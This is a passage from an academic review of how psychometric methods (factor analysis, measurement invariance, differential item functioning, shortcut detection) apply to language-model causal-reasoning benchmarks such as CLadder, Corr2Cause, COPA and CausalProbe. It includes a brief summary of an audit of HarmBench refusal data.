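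Measurement error complicates the calculation. The correction for unreliability, used earlier for CLadder and Corr2Cause, divides each observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If both causal tests have a reliability of 0.80 and the index is perfect, the true correlation between the causal tests is 0.70/0.80 = 0.875, and each correlates with the index at 0.80/√0.80 = 0.89. The partial correlation is then (0.875 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.375. Other reliabilities give very different answers:

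| Reliability of each causal test | Reliability of the index | Corrected partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.04 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.13 |

Errors in the causal tests hide a shared causal ability, but errors in the general ability index can make the tests seem to share one when they don't. An index with a reliability of 0.90 misses some general ability, which stays in the causal scores after the subtraction and makes them agree. Whether the corrected figure is above or below zero depends only on the index's reliability, so researchers need an excellent measure of general ability to show that causal tests measure an ability separate from it.

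Desai and colleagues suggest that future studies subtract the first principal component of all the benchmarks. For causal tests, it would be better to subtract an index made only of non-causal benchmarks. A component that includes the causal tests contains some of whatever the causal tests share, so subtracting it would remove part of the ability being studied. With only a few tests, subtracting it also produces negative correlations by itself, as it did in Krakauer's analysis.

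### Subtracting model size

Kearns controlled for the number of parameters instead of general ability. He used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which no earlier model had beaten the average human rater. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, tracking shuffled objects and working out dates. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64.

For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its size. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance, depending on the task. After Kearns subtracted these predictions, the average correlation fell to 0.48. The partial correlation formula gives about the same result if size explains 31% of the variance in every task. So size explains some of the agreement between tasks, but most of it remains. What remains still partly reflects general ability, because models of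 the same size differ in the quality and quantity of their training.

An ordinary factor analysis of these scores produced a dominant factor with 72% of the common variance. Models' levels on this factor followed their size fairly closely (R² = 0.47), and Kearns suspected that the factor was little more than size in disguise. The thesis therefore proposes a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences several capabilities and the capabilities influence the scores:

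capability = w × log(size) + residual,
transformed score = sum of (loading × capability) + error.

Each capability has its own w, so some can depend on size more than others. Scores need the transformation because they can't go above 100% or, on average, below the level of guessing. It replaces a score s with log[(s − c)/(1 − s)], apart from a rescaling, where c is the score expected from guessing. On a task with two options, a score of 75% becomes log(0.25/0.25) = 0, and the transformation spreads out scores close to 50% or 100%.

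With this model, the dominant factor disappeared. The three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance, and Kearns concluded that the general factor in earlier studies is best explained as a proxy for size. But Kearns's comparison suggests that transforming the scores made the dominant factor disappear, since a version with transformed scores and no size term gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The new factors also did not separate capability from size, as all three still correlated with size (R² between 0.38 and 0.55).

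Kearns also hid one task at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used those estimates to predict the top 20% of scores on the hidden task. The structured model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and one task, about the timing of events, accounts for 70% of it.

One of the 19 tasks, "causal judgement", has 187 short stories, each with a yes/no question about how a typical person would judge what caused something. The task loads mainly on the second factor, alongside recognising sarcasm and picking the funniest misspelling of a famous name. Results on the other 18 tasks predict the causal judgement score much better than model size does. The squared error was 0.69 using size alone, 0.34 using the structured model and 0.29 using principal components.

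So a model's causal judgement score depends a good deal on skills that other tasks measure, and these seem to involve social and linguistic intuition at least as much as logic. That fits a task about how people assign causes, but it might not hold for Corr2Cause. The analysis couldn't have found a causal factor, because it included only one causal task.

### Two tests of distinctness

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether a group of four "economic" benchmarks measures anything that eight other benchmarks don't. The economic benchmarks imitate paid work, such as handling a bank's customer requests, while the others cover science, knowledge, coding and following instructions. The scores came from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and covered 421 configurations, each one model at one reasoning setting. All the main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on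 all 12 benchmarks.

In a three-factor solution, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. Companies no longer publish the sizes of most leading models, so Zhu used release date instead, which explained about half of the variation in the first factor (R² = 0.505). After Zhu subtracted the date trend from every benchmark, the factor's share fell to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points just missed the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance, and its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so there may have been no real drop. When Zhu kept only one configuration per model, leaving 89 models, the drop was 24.1 points.

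Zhu then tested whether the economic benchmarks formed a separate factor after the date trend was removed. They did not, because parallel analysis kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded at 0.50 or more on the same one. But that factor was not specifically economic, since a test of difficult coding tasks loaded on it at 0.82 and a general knowledge test loaded at 0.69, higher than two of the economic benchmarks.

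The predictive test supported the opposite conclusion. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11, summarised either as a plain average or as three factor scores. To avoid leaks, Zhu re-estimated the factors each time without the configurations whose scores were being predicted. The average explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81%. Using the factors instead of the average reduced the squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055.

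This result depends on the prediction method. It holds for ridge regression and elastic net, which are linear methods that add up weighted scores. With random forests and gradient boosting, which are tree-based methods that repeatedly split the configurations into groups, three factors predicted worse than the average, with squared error higher by 0.23 and 0.18 respectively. Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they predicted better overall, and 96 cases are few for tree-based methods. However, the analysis plan didn't specify a method, so a sceptic could object that the positive result depends on a method chosen afterwards.

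It is also odd that the first factor alone explained only 11% of the variance in the hidden scores. A factor that accounts for three quarters of the benchmarks' shared variance should predict those scores about as well as the benchmark average does, so the factor scores may not measure quite what their labels suggest.

### Why the answers differ

The structural test is stricter than the predictive one. In Zhu's sample, parallel analysis would have kept a second factor only if its eigenvalue was above 1.57, and it was 0.91. The predictive test requires only that the extra factors reduce the error by an amount distinguishable from zero, and in this sample a reduction of a few hundredths was enough.

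The two tests also measure different things. Successful prediction from three factors shows that one number is too few to summarise a model, but not that the hidden benchmark measures anything unique, because whatever improves the prediction must also be present in the other benchmarks. The eight non-economic benchmarks gained even more from the extra factors than the economic ones did, by an average of 0.048. Zhu accepts this and concludes that the economic benchmarks belong to a structure with more than one factor but don't form a distinct part of it.

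The causal scores from *CausalEval* show a similar disagreement. Kaiser's rule keeps one factor for COPA, e-CARE, CLadder and Corr2Cause. But the average of the first three tests explains only about 21% of the variance in Corr2Cause scores, while an everyday score (the average of COPA and e-CARE) and a CLadder score, used as separate predictors, explain about 45%. Relying on Kaiser's rule would therefore lose more than half of the available information about Corr2Cause. However, most of that information comes from three reasoning models, and without them the figures are 1% and 11%. All four figures are optimistic because they describe the same models used to fit the predictions.

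A proper study of causal tests would also need non-causal tests in the same formats. Researchers could then compare two factor models, one in which causal test scores depend only on general ability and format, and one that adds a causal factor. If the causal tests share something that general ability and format can't explain, the second factor model should fit clearly better, including on language models whose scores weren't used to choose it.

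For the predictive test, researchers could predict CLadder scores from non-causal tests alone, then add the other causal tests as predictors. Zhu's version kept the other economic benchmarks as predictors throughout, and Zhu notes that withholding them all would be a sharper test. If adding causal tests reduces the error, researchers should check that adding the same number of new non-causal tests doesn't reduce it just as much. They should also choose the prediction method beforehand and hold out near-copies such as LLaMA3-70B and LLaMA3.1-70B together, so that neither helps predict the other.

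### Capabilities that influence one another

Partial correlation, like the adjustment for severity in the hospital example, works if the third variable is a common cause. Here, that means general ability influences performance on both causal tests. But if good causal reasoning helps models do well on general benchmarks, the index is partly an effect of causal reasoning, and controlling for it removes some of what we are looking for.

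If two causal tests correlated at 0.70 with each other and at 0.80 with a general ability index, a single ability could explain all three correlations, with loadings of about 0.84 on each causal test and 0.96 on the index. The correlations don't rule out that this ability is causal reasoning itself. That would be hard to believe if the index included trivia and spelling, but easier if it consisted of science problems.

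Ordinary factor models can't settle the matter, because a correlation between two factors has no direction. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, tried to find the direction using scores on six benchmarks. They took advantage of the fact that most models on the leaderboard they used are modified versions of a few base models. Since the base model influences every capability, they analysed the descendants of each base model separately. Their method has three main steps:

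1. Within each family, split the benchmark scores into independent sources of variation. This is possible if the sources don't follow a normal distribution.
2. Look for three capabilities that combine to produce the benchmark scores in the same way in every family.
3. Find the order of influence among the capabilities that fits all the families best, while letting the strength of each influence differ between families.

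In the best causal order, general ability affects instruction following, which in turn affects mathematics. If so, part of a model's mathematics score reflects how well it follows instructions, such as those on how to present the answer. CLadder scores could depend on instruction following in the same way. A plain factor model would show only that the abilities are correlated.

The study tested the order by training models on IFEval, the benchmark for following instructions. IFEval scores rose by 17 to 47 percentage points. Mathematics scores rose by five and three points in two Qwen models, stayed the same in Llama-3-8B and fell by one point in Gemma-2-9B. These results modestly support the claim that instruction following improves mathematics. The Llama result does not support it, even though the order was derived partly from the Llama-3-8B family.

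The order also fits only four of the eight base models the study considered. And the method can't fully separate a capability from those earlier in the order, so Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues chose the mixtures that best matched individual benchmarks. The label "mathematics" therefore partly reflects that choice. Still, their approach makes explicit which abilities come first, an assumption that partial correlation leaves unstated.

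### A theory of which tests should agree

Under Cronbach and Meehl's approach to validity, researchers must state such assumptions before looking at any scores. The resulting theory, which they called a nomological network, describes what a construct should relate to. Freiesleben proposes four steps for language models: write down the network, build tests of the narrow tasks in it, check whether the scores correlate as predicted, and revise the tests or the network if they don't. His example is reasoning, which a leading theory of human abilities relates to working memory. Reasoning scores should therefore correlate with working memory scores but not with emotional intelligence scores.

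Freiesleben prefers this approach to two others. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence supports each interpretation and use of a score, but Freiesleben thinks this gives too little guidance about what the score measures. Borsboom requires that the attribute being measured exist and cause the scores, which Freiesleben considers too demanding for language models.

Borsboom objects that networks rarely determine which attribute a psychological term refers to, since many different attributes could occupy the same place in the network. Freiesleben replies that this may be a weakness of the small networks psychologists have had to work with. Researchers can give one language model thousands of tests, so they can build much richer networks. But more tests help only if the predictions are specific, because almost any network that predicts positive correlations will pass and almost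 any that predicts a correlation of zero will fail.

For causal reasoning, it makes more sense to predict how far tests agree beyond general ability. If causal reasoning is a single ability, a simple network might predict this:

| | COPA and e-CARE | CLadder | Corr2Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | None | Strong, but weaker if models can use a calculator | None |
| World knowledge | Strong | Weak, and perhaps negative for absurd stories | None |
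| Logic without causal content | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
| A new formal causal test | Moderate | Strong | Strong |

The results in the first three rows would be much the same if causal tests drew on unrelated skills, so confirming them would do little to show whether there is a single ability. Existing results fit the arithmetic row, since Python scripts helped GPT-4o much more on CLadder than on Corr2Cause.

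The last row matters most. If causal reasoning is one ability, scores on a new formal test should still correlate with CLadder and Corr2Cause scores after researchers control for arithmetic, knowledge and logic. The closest existing evidence is the correlation between CLadder and Corr2Cause scores, but nobody has controlled for other abilities in that correlation.

Researchers would need to choose the logic test carefully. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) disabled the parts of three small models that mattered most for each of ten abilities and measured how far benchmark scores fell. In Llama-3.1-8B, scores on LogiQA, a popular logic benchmark, depended most on reasoning about time and everyday causes, and only modestly on deduction. If researchers used LogiQA as their non-causal test, its scores might correlate with COPA scores because both tests require causal reasoning.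 COPA would then seem to lack discriminant validity, when the actual problem was using LogiQA as the non-causal test.

A better comparison for Corr2Cause would be a puzzle with the same structure but no causes, such as a list of one-way roads and a question about which towns a driver can reach. If models' scores on Corr2Cause correlated as strongly with their scores on the road puzzle as with their scores on CLadder, there would be little reason to call what Corr2Cause measures causal.

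When scores conflict with a network, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks before the theory, because benchmark designers are only beginning to check validity. That is reasonable for Corr2Cause, whose ranking of models is unstable. But researchers who always blame the tests could never discover that causal reasoning is several separate skills. They need to decide in advance what result would be evidence against a single ability, such as a partial correlation close to zero between two reliable formal tests in a sample of several hundred unrelated models.

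## Does a causal test measure the same thing in every model?

A study of several hundred language models inevitably includes models that were trained on different data, and only some of them reason at length before answering. Their scores on a causal test are comparable only if the test measures causal reasoning in the same way in every model, a property psychologists call measurement invariance. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high in humid rooms lacks this property, so a higher reading in the bathroom than in the bedroom doesn't show that the bathroom is warmer.

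*Position* (2025), an article that argues against giving AI systems tests designed for people, uses William Meredith's formal definition from 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y),

where X is the score, ξ the ability, g the group and F the distribution of scores. Once we know a model's ability, knowing its group should tell us nothing more about the score it is likely to get.

### Three steps to a fair comparison

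Researchers usually test invariance in steps, with a version of the common factor model that keeps scores in their original units. For a language model in group g, the score on test i is

xᵢ = τᵢ(g) + λᵢ(g) × f + uᵢ,

where f and uᵢ are the factor and the unique part, as before, and the loading λᵢ(g) is now the number of points that each unit of f adds. The new term, τᵢ(g), is the intercept, or the expected score when f is zero. With two groups, A and B, the steps are:

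| Step | Condition | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Same factor pattern (configural invariance) | λᵢ(A) is zero for the same tests as λᵢ(B) | Which tests belong together |
| Equal loadings (metric invariance) | λᵢ(A) = λᵢ(B) for every test | How ability varies within each group and relates to other variables |
| Equal intercepts (scalar invariance) | Equal loadings, and τᵢ(A) = τᵢ(B) for every test | The groups' average abilities |

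At each step, researchers check whether the added condition makes the factor model fit the scores much worse. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) used questionnaire answers from simulated men and women. The comparative fit index was 0.954 with the same factor pattern, 0.953 with equal loadings and 0.932 with equal intercepts. By a common rule of thumb, a drop of more than 0.01 is a failure, so the equal-intercepts step failed and comparing the average traits of the simulated men and women would be risky.

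In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) says that the first two steps are also necessary but not sufficient for comparing language models' averages. When answers fall into ordered categories, thresholds between the categories replace intercepts. A question marked right or wrong has one threshold, which corresponds to its difficulty in item response theory, and its loading corresponds to its discrimination.

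### Equal ability, unequal scores

Suppose two groups of models, A and B, have the same average causal ability, f = 5 (all figures in this example are invented). On a yes/no causal test, the expected score is 30 + 6f in group A and 20 + 6f in group B, because models in group B often give their verdict inside a long reply, where the marking program misses it. Group A therefore averages 60 and group B 50. On another causal test, the expected score is 10 + 8f in both groups, so both average 50.

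Someone who saw only the yes/no scores would wrongly conclude that group A was ahead by 10/6, or about 1.7 units of ability. Examining the scores within each group would not reveal the mistake, because the loadings are equal, so an extra unit of ability adds six points in both.

Unequal intercepts can also make unrelated tests correlate. Suppose that within each group, scores on two tests are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 5, but the marking problem lowers group B's scores by ten points on both tests. In a sample with equal numbers from each group, the group averages lie five points above and below the overall average. This raises the variance of each test from 25 to 50 and their covariance from 0 to 25, so the correlation is 25/50 = 0.5. A correlation across a mixed sample is therefore good evidence of a shared ability only if the tests work the same way in each group.

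*GYROval* (2026) describes a dispute over full invariance in research on cultural values. Christian Welzel and colleagues call the requirement excessively restrictive, while Bart Meuleman and colleagues reply that ignoring violations distorts conclusions. Predicting scores on a similar test doesn't require full invariance. But Meuleman and colleagues seem right about claims that one group of models has more causal ability than another, since such a claim would be false in the example above.

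### Finding unfair questions

A single question can also be easier for one group than for another even when the groups are matched on ability, which is called differential item functioning. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) describes the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, a standard way of detecting it. Researchers sort models into bands by total score, compare the groups' answers to a question within each band, and combine the results.

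The hospital example can be reused here with a tenth of the numbers. Low-scoring models replace severely ill patients, ordinary models replace treated patients, and a right answer to one question replaces recovery:

| Band | Ordinary models | Right answers | Reasoning models | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low total score | 40 | 20 (50%) | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| High total score | 10 | 9 (90%) | 40 | 32 (80%) |
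| All | 50 | 29 (58%) | 50 | 36 (72%) |

The question looks easier for reasoning models, but only because more of them have high total scores. Within each band, ordinary models do ten points better. The procedure summarises this as an odds ratio:

Σ(AₖDₖ/Nₖ) / Σ(BₖCₖ/Nₖ),

where A and B are the numbers of right and wrong answers from ordinary models in band k, C and D are the same for reasoning models, and N is the number of models in the band. Here it equals (20 × 6/50 + 9 × 8/50) / (20 × 4/50 + 1 × 32/50) = 1.71. Where an ordinary model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, an equally able reasoning model has about a 37% chance.

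To check whether luck could explain the difference, researchers compare the ordinary models' 29 right answers with the 27.4 expected if a model's group made no difference. The test statistic is 0.37, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 1,000 models and the same percentages, it would be 7.5, which is significant. So even 100 models can be too few to detect a sizeable bias in one question.

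The procedure also can't detect a bias that affects every question equally. If every question were easier for reasoning models, those models' total scores would rise, and the procedure would match them with more capable ordinary models. Researchers can avoid this by matching models on "anchor" questions that they have good reason to consider fair.

### Languages, developers and familiar questions

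Researchers have begun to look for such biases in general benchmarks. For *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 models the same questions in several languages. They chose as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. On average, 48.3% of the other questions in a school mathematics benchmark and 31.8% of those in MMLU were significantly easier or harder, relative to English, than the anchors predicted. Across both benchmarks, the chance of a right answer shifted by about 22 percentage points on average.

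The loadings seem to change as well. Between pairs of languages, the average rank correlation was about 0.5 for questions' difficulties but only about 0.1 for their discriminations. The models all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones might be more consistent. Models in CaLM scored higher in English than in Chinese in almost 90% of causal scenarios. Those averages can't show whether the models reason worse in Chinese or translation changed what the questions measure.

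The developer of a model can matter too. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) compared five model families, including Llama and Qwen, on five general benchmarks. They kept the half of each benchmark's questions with the least differential functioning between families and ranked the models again. The overall rankings barely changed. But on four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped places, which was 17 to 29 points more than with random sets of the same number of questions. A gap as small as o3-mini's 0.2-point lead over DeepSeek-R1 on CLadder could easily reverse.

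Models that saw a test's questions during training may also have an advantage over equally able models that did not. In CaLM, models did better on public questions than on newly written ones at the intervention and counterfactual levels, but slightly worse on public questions about causal discovery. Some models may have trained on public tests such as CRASS, but CaLM's public and new questions also differ in content, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of having seen the public ones. A better study would compare models that do equally well on new causal questions, some trained before the old questions came out and some after, on their answers to the old questions.

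### When the prompt changes

Changing the prompt may in effect change what a test measures, even for the same model. CaLM used nine prompts and, for each of its 21 scenarios, correlated the models' accuracy under one prompt with their accuracy under another. It then took the median correlation across scenarios.

Two of the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, one without examples ("zero-shot") and the other with worked examples. The median correlation between scores under the two prompts was no higher than 0.5, whether the researchers used all 28 models, three strong ones (GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2) or the other 25. A correlation of 0.5 means that one set of scores explains a quarter of the variance in the other, so in at least half of the scenarios, a model's score under one prompt was a poor guide to its score under the other.

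Changing the wording mattered less than adding examples. Scores from a plain question correlated strongly with scores from the zero-shot prompt, but not with scores from prompts with worked examples. A worked example may show the model which formula to use, so that the test measures how well it copies a procedure rather than whether it can choose one. But many of CaLM's models were guessing in many scenarios, which also lowers correlations. Lin treats most differences between prompts as a matter of reliability, which seems the safer interpretation. In either case, it would be a mistake to compare one model's score with worked examples to another's on a plain question.

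### The reasoning models' lead on CLadder

In *CausalEval*, the three reasoning models scored about 90% on CLadder, while the 12 ordinary models scored 52% to 70%. The reasoning models had no such lead on everyday tests, even on e-CARE, where the ordinary models' scores left room for one. Yu and colleagues conclude that extended thinking mainly improves structured causal reasoning rather than causal understanding in general.

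Part of the gap comes from the prompt. The ordinary models had to answer directly, whereas a reasoning model works through a problem without being asked. When Yu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to reason step by step, its CLadder score rose from 62% to 76%, and worked examples raised it to 84%. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from the same base, scored 92%. Each score comes from only 100 questions, so the remaining eight-point difference is less than two standard errors. But step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score only from 61% to 69% and Claude 3.5's from 70% to 72%, so the prompt is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

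The rest could be a real difference in ability. Formal causal reasoning may be separate from everyday causal knowledge, and reasoning models may be better at the formal kind. The intercepts could also differ. If reasoning models make fewer arithmetic mistakes, they will score higher on CLadder than ordinary models with the same causal ability. Or the loadings could differ, because ordinary models that mostly guess will score about 50% whatever their causal ability.

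To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need answers to individual questions from many reasoning and ordinary models, all with room to write out their working. Four comparisons would help:

- Give every model a calculator. If reasoning models lead because of arithmetic, the gap on CLadder should shrink. If they are better at causal reasoning, it should mostly remain.
- Add questions that use the same causal graphs but require no calculation, such as which variables to adjust for. A lead in causal reasoning should appear on these too.
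- Match the models on a separate formal causal test, then apply the Mantel-Haenszel procedure to CLadder. Matching on the CLadder total would hide any advantage that applied to all its questions.
- Estimate CLadder's loading separately for each type of model, leaving out models that score no better than chance. If the loadings differ, a point on CLadder doesn't represent the same amount of ability in both groups.

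### An audit of a safety benchmark

An October 2026 audit of HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that models should refuse, shows how researchers could do this for causal tests. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues asked whether a single tendency to refuse could explain 81 models' results on 398 requests. They left out three similar data sets because the models passed 92% to 94% of the items, which left too little variation to analyse.

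Stewart and colleagues first tested how many dimensions the results needed. They hid a fifth of the results and compared how well different statistical models predicted the hidden part, using log-loss, which is lower when a statistical model gives a higher probability to what happened. The best version with one dimension had a log-loss of 0.322. A version with three dimensions, for direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text, had 0.258. Direct and contextual refusal correlated at 0.785, but copyright refusal correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. The researchers suggest that copyright results depend mostly on which texts a language model has memorised.

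Next they compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, using the Mantel-Haenszel procedure with three ability bands. Testing 398 items would produce many false alarms, so they simulated 5,000 sets of results without bias and flagged an item only if its value was more extreme than the largest value in 95% of the simulations. When they matched models on the total score, they flagged 13 items. When they matched models separately on each type of request, only one remained.

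Comparing models with equal total scores can produce such flags even when every item is fair within its own type. Suppose one developer's models are better at refusing copyright requests and another's are better at refusing direct ones. Among models with equal totals, the first developer's will do better on copyright items and worse on direct ones. A combined score for CLadder and e-CARE would have the same problem, because reasoning models would probably do better on the CLadder questions and worse on the e-CARE questions than other models with the same total.

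The audit also shows that a large gap in scores need not involve unfair questions. Models available only through their developers' services passed 77.6% of items on average, while models that anyone can download passed 50.7%, but the audit flagged no items when comparing the two groups. With so few models, the procedure could easily miss a moderate bias. Stewart and colleagues warn that matching models on narrower scores can hide real differences between developers, because those scores are calculated from the same items being tested for bias.

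### Does structure found in people carry over?

In one study of young children, scores on several causal tasks fitted a single factor. Research on questionnaires gives reason to doubt that the same tasks would form a single factor in language models. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires designed for people, on subjects such as personality, empathy and anxiety. They reduced each questionnaire to one score and ran a principal component analysis on the scores.

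The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance. With this many models, we would expect about 8% if the questionnaires were unrelated. The component correlated, positively or negatively, at more than 0.5 with 32 of the 45 scores. It seems to reflect partly how readily a model claims inner experiences, such as dizziness or grief, and partly how far it gives socially desirable answers. Human ratings of the questions on these two properties and four others explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly the questions related to the component. The study is not a formal test of invariance, because Plisiecki and colleagues didn't analyse people's answers in the same way.

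A more direct comparison uses pairs of scales worded in opposite directions, so that someone who agrees with one should disagree with the other. According to research cited in *GYROval*, the correlation between such scales ranges from −0.69 to −0.82 in people, but from 0.61 to 0.81 in language models, which tend to agree with both.

Causal tests have right answers, so a habit of agreeing matters less than it does on a questionnaire. It can still affect scores, as it did for the models tested in CaLM that kept giving the same answer. Because of the questionnaire results, researchers have to check whether causal reasoning has the same structure in models and people, though those results don't show that it differs.

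### Are language models a population?

Using factor analysis on language models is itself open to objection. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out that factor analysis requires a sample from a population, and that it is hard to say what the population of language models is. Factor analysis also assumes that the loadings are the same for every member of the population. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) goes further and argues that language models don't meet the assumptions of factor analysis.

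Many models are also modified copies of others, so their test results aren't independent. *Independence Tests for Language Models*, also from 2025, examined 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture and found that they belonged to just six unrelated families.

One reply is to limit the conclusions to the models tested, as they were at that time. Stewart and colleagues do this for their 81 models, which they call a convenience sample. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether one score can summarise today's leading models, since it may be possible to test nearly all of them. It doesn't help predict how next year's models will behave.

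Researchers can also check whether their results depend on which models they include. Zheng and Yang repeated their analysis with fewer models from each owner, and then with each of the five families left out in turn, and the main pattern held each time. For causal tests, the obvious models to leave out are the reasoning models, and doing so reduces the correlation between CLadder and Corr2Cause from 0.66 to 0.27.

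That drop doesn't necessarily mean that the tests work differently in reasoning models, since leaving out strong models also narrows the range of ability. Loadings in original units are more stable than correlations when the range changes. If each unit of ability adds six points to a score, it does so whether the sample is mixed or contains only strong models. Testing for invariance therefore partly answers the objection, because loadings and intercepts that stay the same across very different groups depend less on which models were sampled.

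If the loadings differ between groups of language models, researchers could use mixture factor models, which *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* recommends. These allow for hidden subgroups in a sample, each with its own loadings, so researchers don't have to decide beforehand whether reasoning models form a separate group. But estimating each subgroup's loadings requires enough unrelated language models, and *CausalEval* has only three reasoning models, two from the same developer.

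## Right answers reached by shortcuts

Language models might not be reasoning about causes even if a causal test works the same way in all of them and the models that do well on it also do well on other causal tests. They could all be using a shortcut that gets the right answer without using the causal structure. For instance, if the correct option were usually the longest, a model could do well on every test by choosing the longest option.

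### How to tell a shortcut from a competence

A model is competent at a type of causal question if its answers depend on the causal structure and not on the question's wording. Researchers can test this by rewording a question without changing its structure, which should leave the model's answer the same. They can also change the structure while keeping the wording as similar as possible, and the answer should then change.

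The hospital example can be used for both. For the first, the patients become fields, severe illness becomes poor soil and the treatment becomes a fertiliser. The effect is still ten percentage points. For the second, the table of patients and recoveries stays the same, but doctors now toss a coin to decide whom to treat, and record "severe" or "mild" a week later. The treatment then raises the share of patients who are severely ill from 20% to 80% and lowers recovery from 72% to 58%, so the effect is a harm of fourteen points instead of a benefit of ten.

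A model that always compares patients within each row gets the first hospital right and the second wrong. A model that always compares the totals does the reverse. Both get half of the questions right, just like a model that guesses. A better scoring method gives credit only when a model gets both hospitals right. The two rigid models then score zero, and a model that guesses between "helps" and "harms" scores 25%.

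Neither changing a test's wording nor changing its structure is conclusive. New wording may be harder to read, so a lower score doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. A changed structure exposes only the shortcuts that the test's designer thought of.

### One factor without any causal reasoning

Whether causal reasoning is one capability and whether models have it are separate questions. Suppose a single shortcut solves 60% of the yes/no questions on each of three causal tests, and models guess on every question they don't answer with the shortcut. A model that never uses the shortcut scores 50% on all three tests, a model that always uses it scores 80%, and models that sometimes use it score in between. If each model uses the shortcut equally often on all three tests, its scores match apart from luck, so the tests correlate perfectly. A factor analysis would then find one very strong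 factor, even though none of the models reasons about causes.

Causal skills can also be real but separate. Some models might handle confounding correctly however a question is worded, while others do the same for counterfactuals. Explaining their scores would then take two factors.

The very high correlations among COPA, e-CARE and CRASS may therefore also arise because models differ in how well they pick the option that usually appears near the premise in ordinary text. That shortcut would work on all three tests.

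### The causal parrots argument

In 2023, Matej Zečević and three colleagues argued that language models are "causal parrots", which repeat causal statements but can't reason causally. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Language models learn from text. They don't act on the world and see what happens.
2. Observations alone don't determine what an intervention would do.
3. But people write causal facts down, such as the fact that altitude affects temperature. A model can learn which words go together in these statements, as it learns any other correlation.
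4. When a model answers a causal question correctly, it is using correlations of this kind.
5. So its right answers aren't causal inference, and it will fail when its training text contains no suitable facts.

The second step relies on a theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues, which is about measurements of the variables themselves, such as the hospital's records. Medical articles also contain the results of randomised trials and doctors' beliefs about what causes what, as noted in the third step, so the theorem can't show that models lack causal information. It also doesn't rule out a model learning to calculate with a causal graph when the question supplies one, as CLadder's questions do.

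Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, make a narrower argument about training. They use the term "rung collapse" for a model using reasoning from a lower level of the causal ladder to answer a question from a higher one. They point out that training that rewards only the final output can't distinguish the two kinds of reasoning when both give the same output. In the original hospital, however, the associational answer is a loss and the interventional answer is a gain, so training on such problems would penalise a model that confused them. The argument therefore explains why shortcuts survive when the training questions don't expose them, but it doesn't show that models can learn only shortcuts.

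Chang and Geng also simulated simple learners, not language models, in a world where a hidden cause made X and Y correlate. A learner rewarded only for outcomes became 99% sure that X causes Y. One that also recorded the results of its own interventions put the probability at 1%. The second step does apply to the first learner, because it had no reports of anyone else's experiments.

Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a model predicts each word from the words before it, although sentences often mention an effect before its cause. They conclude that models can do only "level-1" reasoning, which retrieves causal knowledge from memory or from the text they are given, and not "level-2" reasoning, which derives new causal knowledge.

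That conclusion doesn't follow, because a model has read the whole question before it answers, and predicting the next word doesn't prevent it from treating a later event in the text as the cause. Similarly, models can learn to multiply even though we write the digits of a product from left to right and carrying goes from right to left.

Zečević and colleagues offered the remaining step, the fourth, as a conjecture about what models do. If it is right, models will do badly on causes they haven't read about.

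### Causes that models haven't read about

Chi and colleagues tested this prediction with CausalProbe 2024. They collected BBC and *Guardian* articles published between January and April 2024, after the training data of the four models they tested had been gathered, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write questions about them. The hard version includes false cause-effect pairs made up to mislead the solver. These are the percentages of right answers to direct questions:

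| Model | COPA | e-CARE | CausalProbe, easy | CausalProbe, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2 | 68.4 | 61.6 | 56.5 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 93.7 | 77.8 | 71.5 | 65.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94.8 | 81.4 | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.1 | 86.1 | 75.8 | 69.2 |

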